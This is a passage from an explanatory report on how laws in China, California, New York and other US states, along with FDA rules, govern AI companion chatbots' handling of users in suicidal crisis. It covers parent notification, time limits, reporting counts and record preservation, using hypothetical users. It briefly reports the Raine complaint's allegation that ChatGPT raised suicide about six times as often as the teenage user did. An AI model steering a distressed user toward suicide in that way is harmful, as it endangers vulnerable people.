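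China requires a service to generate calming content, as well as encourage the person to seek help, when a user shows extreme emotion. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Press reports said the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required a human to take over the conversation. The final measures contain no such requirement, so the chatbot could keep replying while the provider tries to reach the contact.

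That duty is hard to meet when most alarms are false. In the earlier example, about 10,000 families a week would get a mistaken call. The measures apply only when the danger is clear, so a provider could reserve contact for cases that pass a second check and human review.

Adam's Law gives operators two options when they find a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. They can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as long as this does not put the child at risk of serious harm and they tell the child. Or they can offer the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. If the child has disclosed abuse at home, using the helpline avoids alerting the person who may be hurting them.

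Two time limits in the law could also affect a frozen policy for children. By default, a child can chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, with no exception for a crisis. A child who discloses suicidal thoughts 58 minutes into a chat could be cut off two minutes later. An operator could end the ordinary chat on time but leave the helpline connection and crisis instructions on the screen.

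The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. A line such as "We can keep talking while you decide whom to contact" is probably acceptable, because it directs the child to a person. "I'm always here for you" is much harder to defend. Clinicians who approve a script for adults will need to check it again before children see it.

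Some states restrict therapy by chatbots more directly. Illinois's law, as enacted in August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. It also bars companies from selling AI therapy without a licensed professional. Nevada's 2025 law forbids providers from claiming that an AI system can give professional mental health care. Utah's law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits companies' ability to sell or share what users type. Tennessee has since added a law on mental health and AI, in force from 1 July 2026, according to WashU Law.

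These laws may limit what a scripted reply can offer. Giving someone a crisis number is unlikely to count as therapy, but helping them write a full safety plan looks more like what a clinician does. An operator that wanted its chatbot to help with safety plans would need legal advice for each state, and might decide to have the chatbot help the person call a clinician instead.

Penalties vary widely. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that New York can fine an operator up to $15,000 a day, which comes to nearly $5.5 million over a year. China's largest fine for a violation that harms someone's life or health is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, though regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. In California, an injured user can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law gives users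 no such right, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### Rules on changing the system later

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to complete a documented risk assessment before offering Californians a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use. A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The definition could cover a new model, or a change to the system prompt or detector threshold that noticeably alters crisis replies. The assessment resembles the review in a frozen response policy, except that the operator conducts it and no outside clinician has to approve it.

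Operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue will need an independent child safety audit by 2029 and then every two years. They will also need one before releasing a substantial modification that their own assessment links to greater risk for children. The audit rules exempt smaller companies until 2032, so many small companion apps will have no auditor checking their assessments until then.

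The emergency fixes described earlier, restoring the last approved version or switching to a static message, fit these rules best if the operator has assessed both in advance. Staff could then act immediately and complete the paperwork for a permanent fix afterwards.

China requires a safety assessment before a service launches, when new technology causes a major change to it, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider handles training data and how it recognises and responds to users in extreme situations. China also requires providers to update their training data regularly and keep improving performance. A provider can freeze its crisis replies between reviews, but leaving the whole system unchanged for years would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

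Medical devices are subject to stricter rules. In the United States, software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including mental illness. The intended use matters more than how a particular user uses it, so Tomas's disclosure would not turn a writing assistant into a device. An app sold as a treatment for depression would probably be one, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would expect evidence before allowing its sale.

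A significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes three parts of the plan: the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

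Such a plan would suit a crisis detector well. A maker might promise to retrain the detector on new slang twice a year and release the result only if sensitivity stays above 90% (an invented threshold) on fresh cases labelled by clinicians. It could not use that plan to turn an education tool into a treatment for suicidal patients. Freely generated replies are harder to cover because the maker must specify changes in advance, and a new language model may alter thousands of replies in ways nobody can list.

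Adam's Law relies on the same federal system. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it was designed for that purpose and meets federal rules for medical devices and health privacy. A company that wants to offer children more than referral and support therefore has a reason to seek FDA review. In China, services that provide health care must follow the health authorities' rules as well as the measures on human-like interaction.

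### What operators must count

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must report how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and how they prevent their chatbots from discussing suicide inappropriately. The reports may not contain identifiers or personal information about users, and the office will publish data from them.

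A counter can produce that number without storing conversations. The invented record of Tomas's session would expire on 9 January 2027, months before the first report is due, but the counter for 2026 would include his notice. The statute requires a count of the notices the operator issued, so a person who saw three notices counts three times.

The count will be much easier to collect than to interpret. Suppose the service with one million weekly users shows one notice to every person it flags each week. It would report about 589,000 notices a year, about 70,000 of them shown to people in crisis. If it lowered the threshold so that sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 95%, it would report 2.7 million notices, with no increase in distress among its users.

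A detector that caught only half the crises but had 99.9% specificity would produce about 91,000 notices a year and miss 750 people in crisis every week. Readers of the state's website might wrongly conclude from that count that the company had the safest users.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report both how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide (California Legislature). The second count could have been useful evidence about the chatbot's replies. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam Raine did. A raw count would still need careful interpretation, since a chatbot that asks a distressed user directly about suicide may be doing what clinicians recommend.

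SB 243 also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't list any. An operator could make its figures more useful by publishing the detector's version, its threshold, and its sensitivity and specificity on recent cases. These details contain no personal data, so the operator could post them on its website with the protocol.

### Keeping a record that the user wants deleted

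Lena, a hypothetical 15-year-old in California, uses a companion chatbot. In August 2027 she tells it that she plans to hurt herself that night. The chatbot refers her to a crisis service. The operator judges the threat credible and imminent, notifies her mother through their linked accounts, and tells Lena that it has done so. The next day, Lena asks the operator to delete everything.

Once the operator notifies the parent, Adam's Law requires it to preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The operator must keep the record for at least three years in a form it can export, and it may not delete Lena's account while it holds such a record. The same duty begins if the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

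| What the operator holds about Lena | How long it keeps it | What it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis conversation | At least until August 2030 | Investigations, legal claims and valid access requests; no training |
| Her account | While it holds the conversation | Whatever use of the service she and her mother choose |
| Other chats with no sign of self-harm | Until deletion under the normal schedule | Nothing after deletion |
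| The referral notice | In the total for 2027, reported in 2028 | Published statistics without her identity |

The operator can respect part of Lena's request by deleting her ordinary chats, moving the crisis conversation to a restricted store, and stopping the chatbot from drawing on it. Her do-not-learn flag then has to last as long as the preserved copy, at least three years.

Preservation also reduces Lena's privacy. The law does not stop a parent from using California's general privacy law to request a child's personal information, so her mother may be able to read what Lena wrote. That could be dangerous if the conversation was about her mother. The law makes an exception to parental notification when notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child, and an operator should check for the same risk before answering an access request.

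The duty to preserve begins only after the operator notifies a parent or learns of serious harm. An operator that offered Lena a direct helpline connection instead of notifying a parent, then deleted the chat overnight, might have nothing to preserve if her family reported her death a week later. Keeping such conversations for perhaps 30 days would narrow that gap without storing every child's chats for years. Tomas is an adult, so Adam's Law would not require the operator to keep his chats.

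China and Europe also have rules for both deleting data and keeping it. In China, users can delete their chat history, but providers must keep legally required network logs and retain records when they find a major safety risk. A provider could delete the conversation text and keep a log of which software ran and what action it took, unless the text itself is evidence of the risk. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims.

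A court can also order an operator to stop deleting records altogether, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. An operator should be able to place a hold on particular records and note the legal reason, the date and the permitted uses. When the hold ends, the software can delete any overdue records. Without these notes, staff may keep everything forever because nobody remembers why they saved it.
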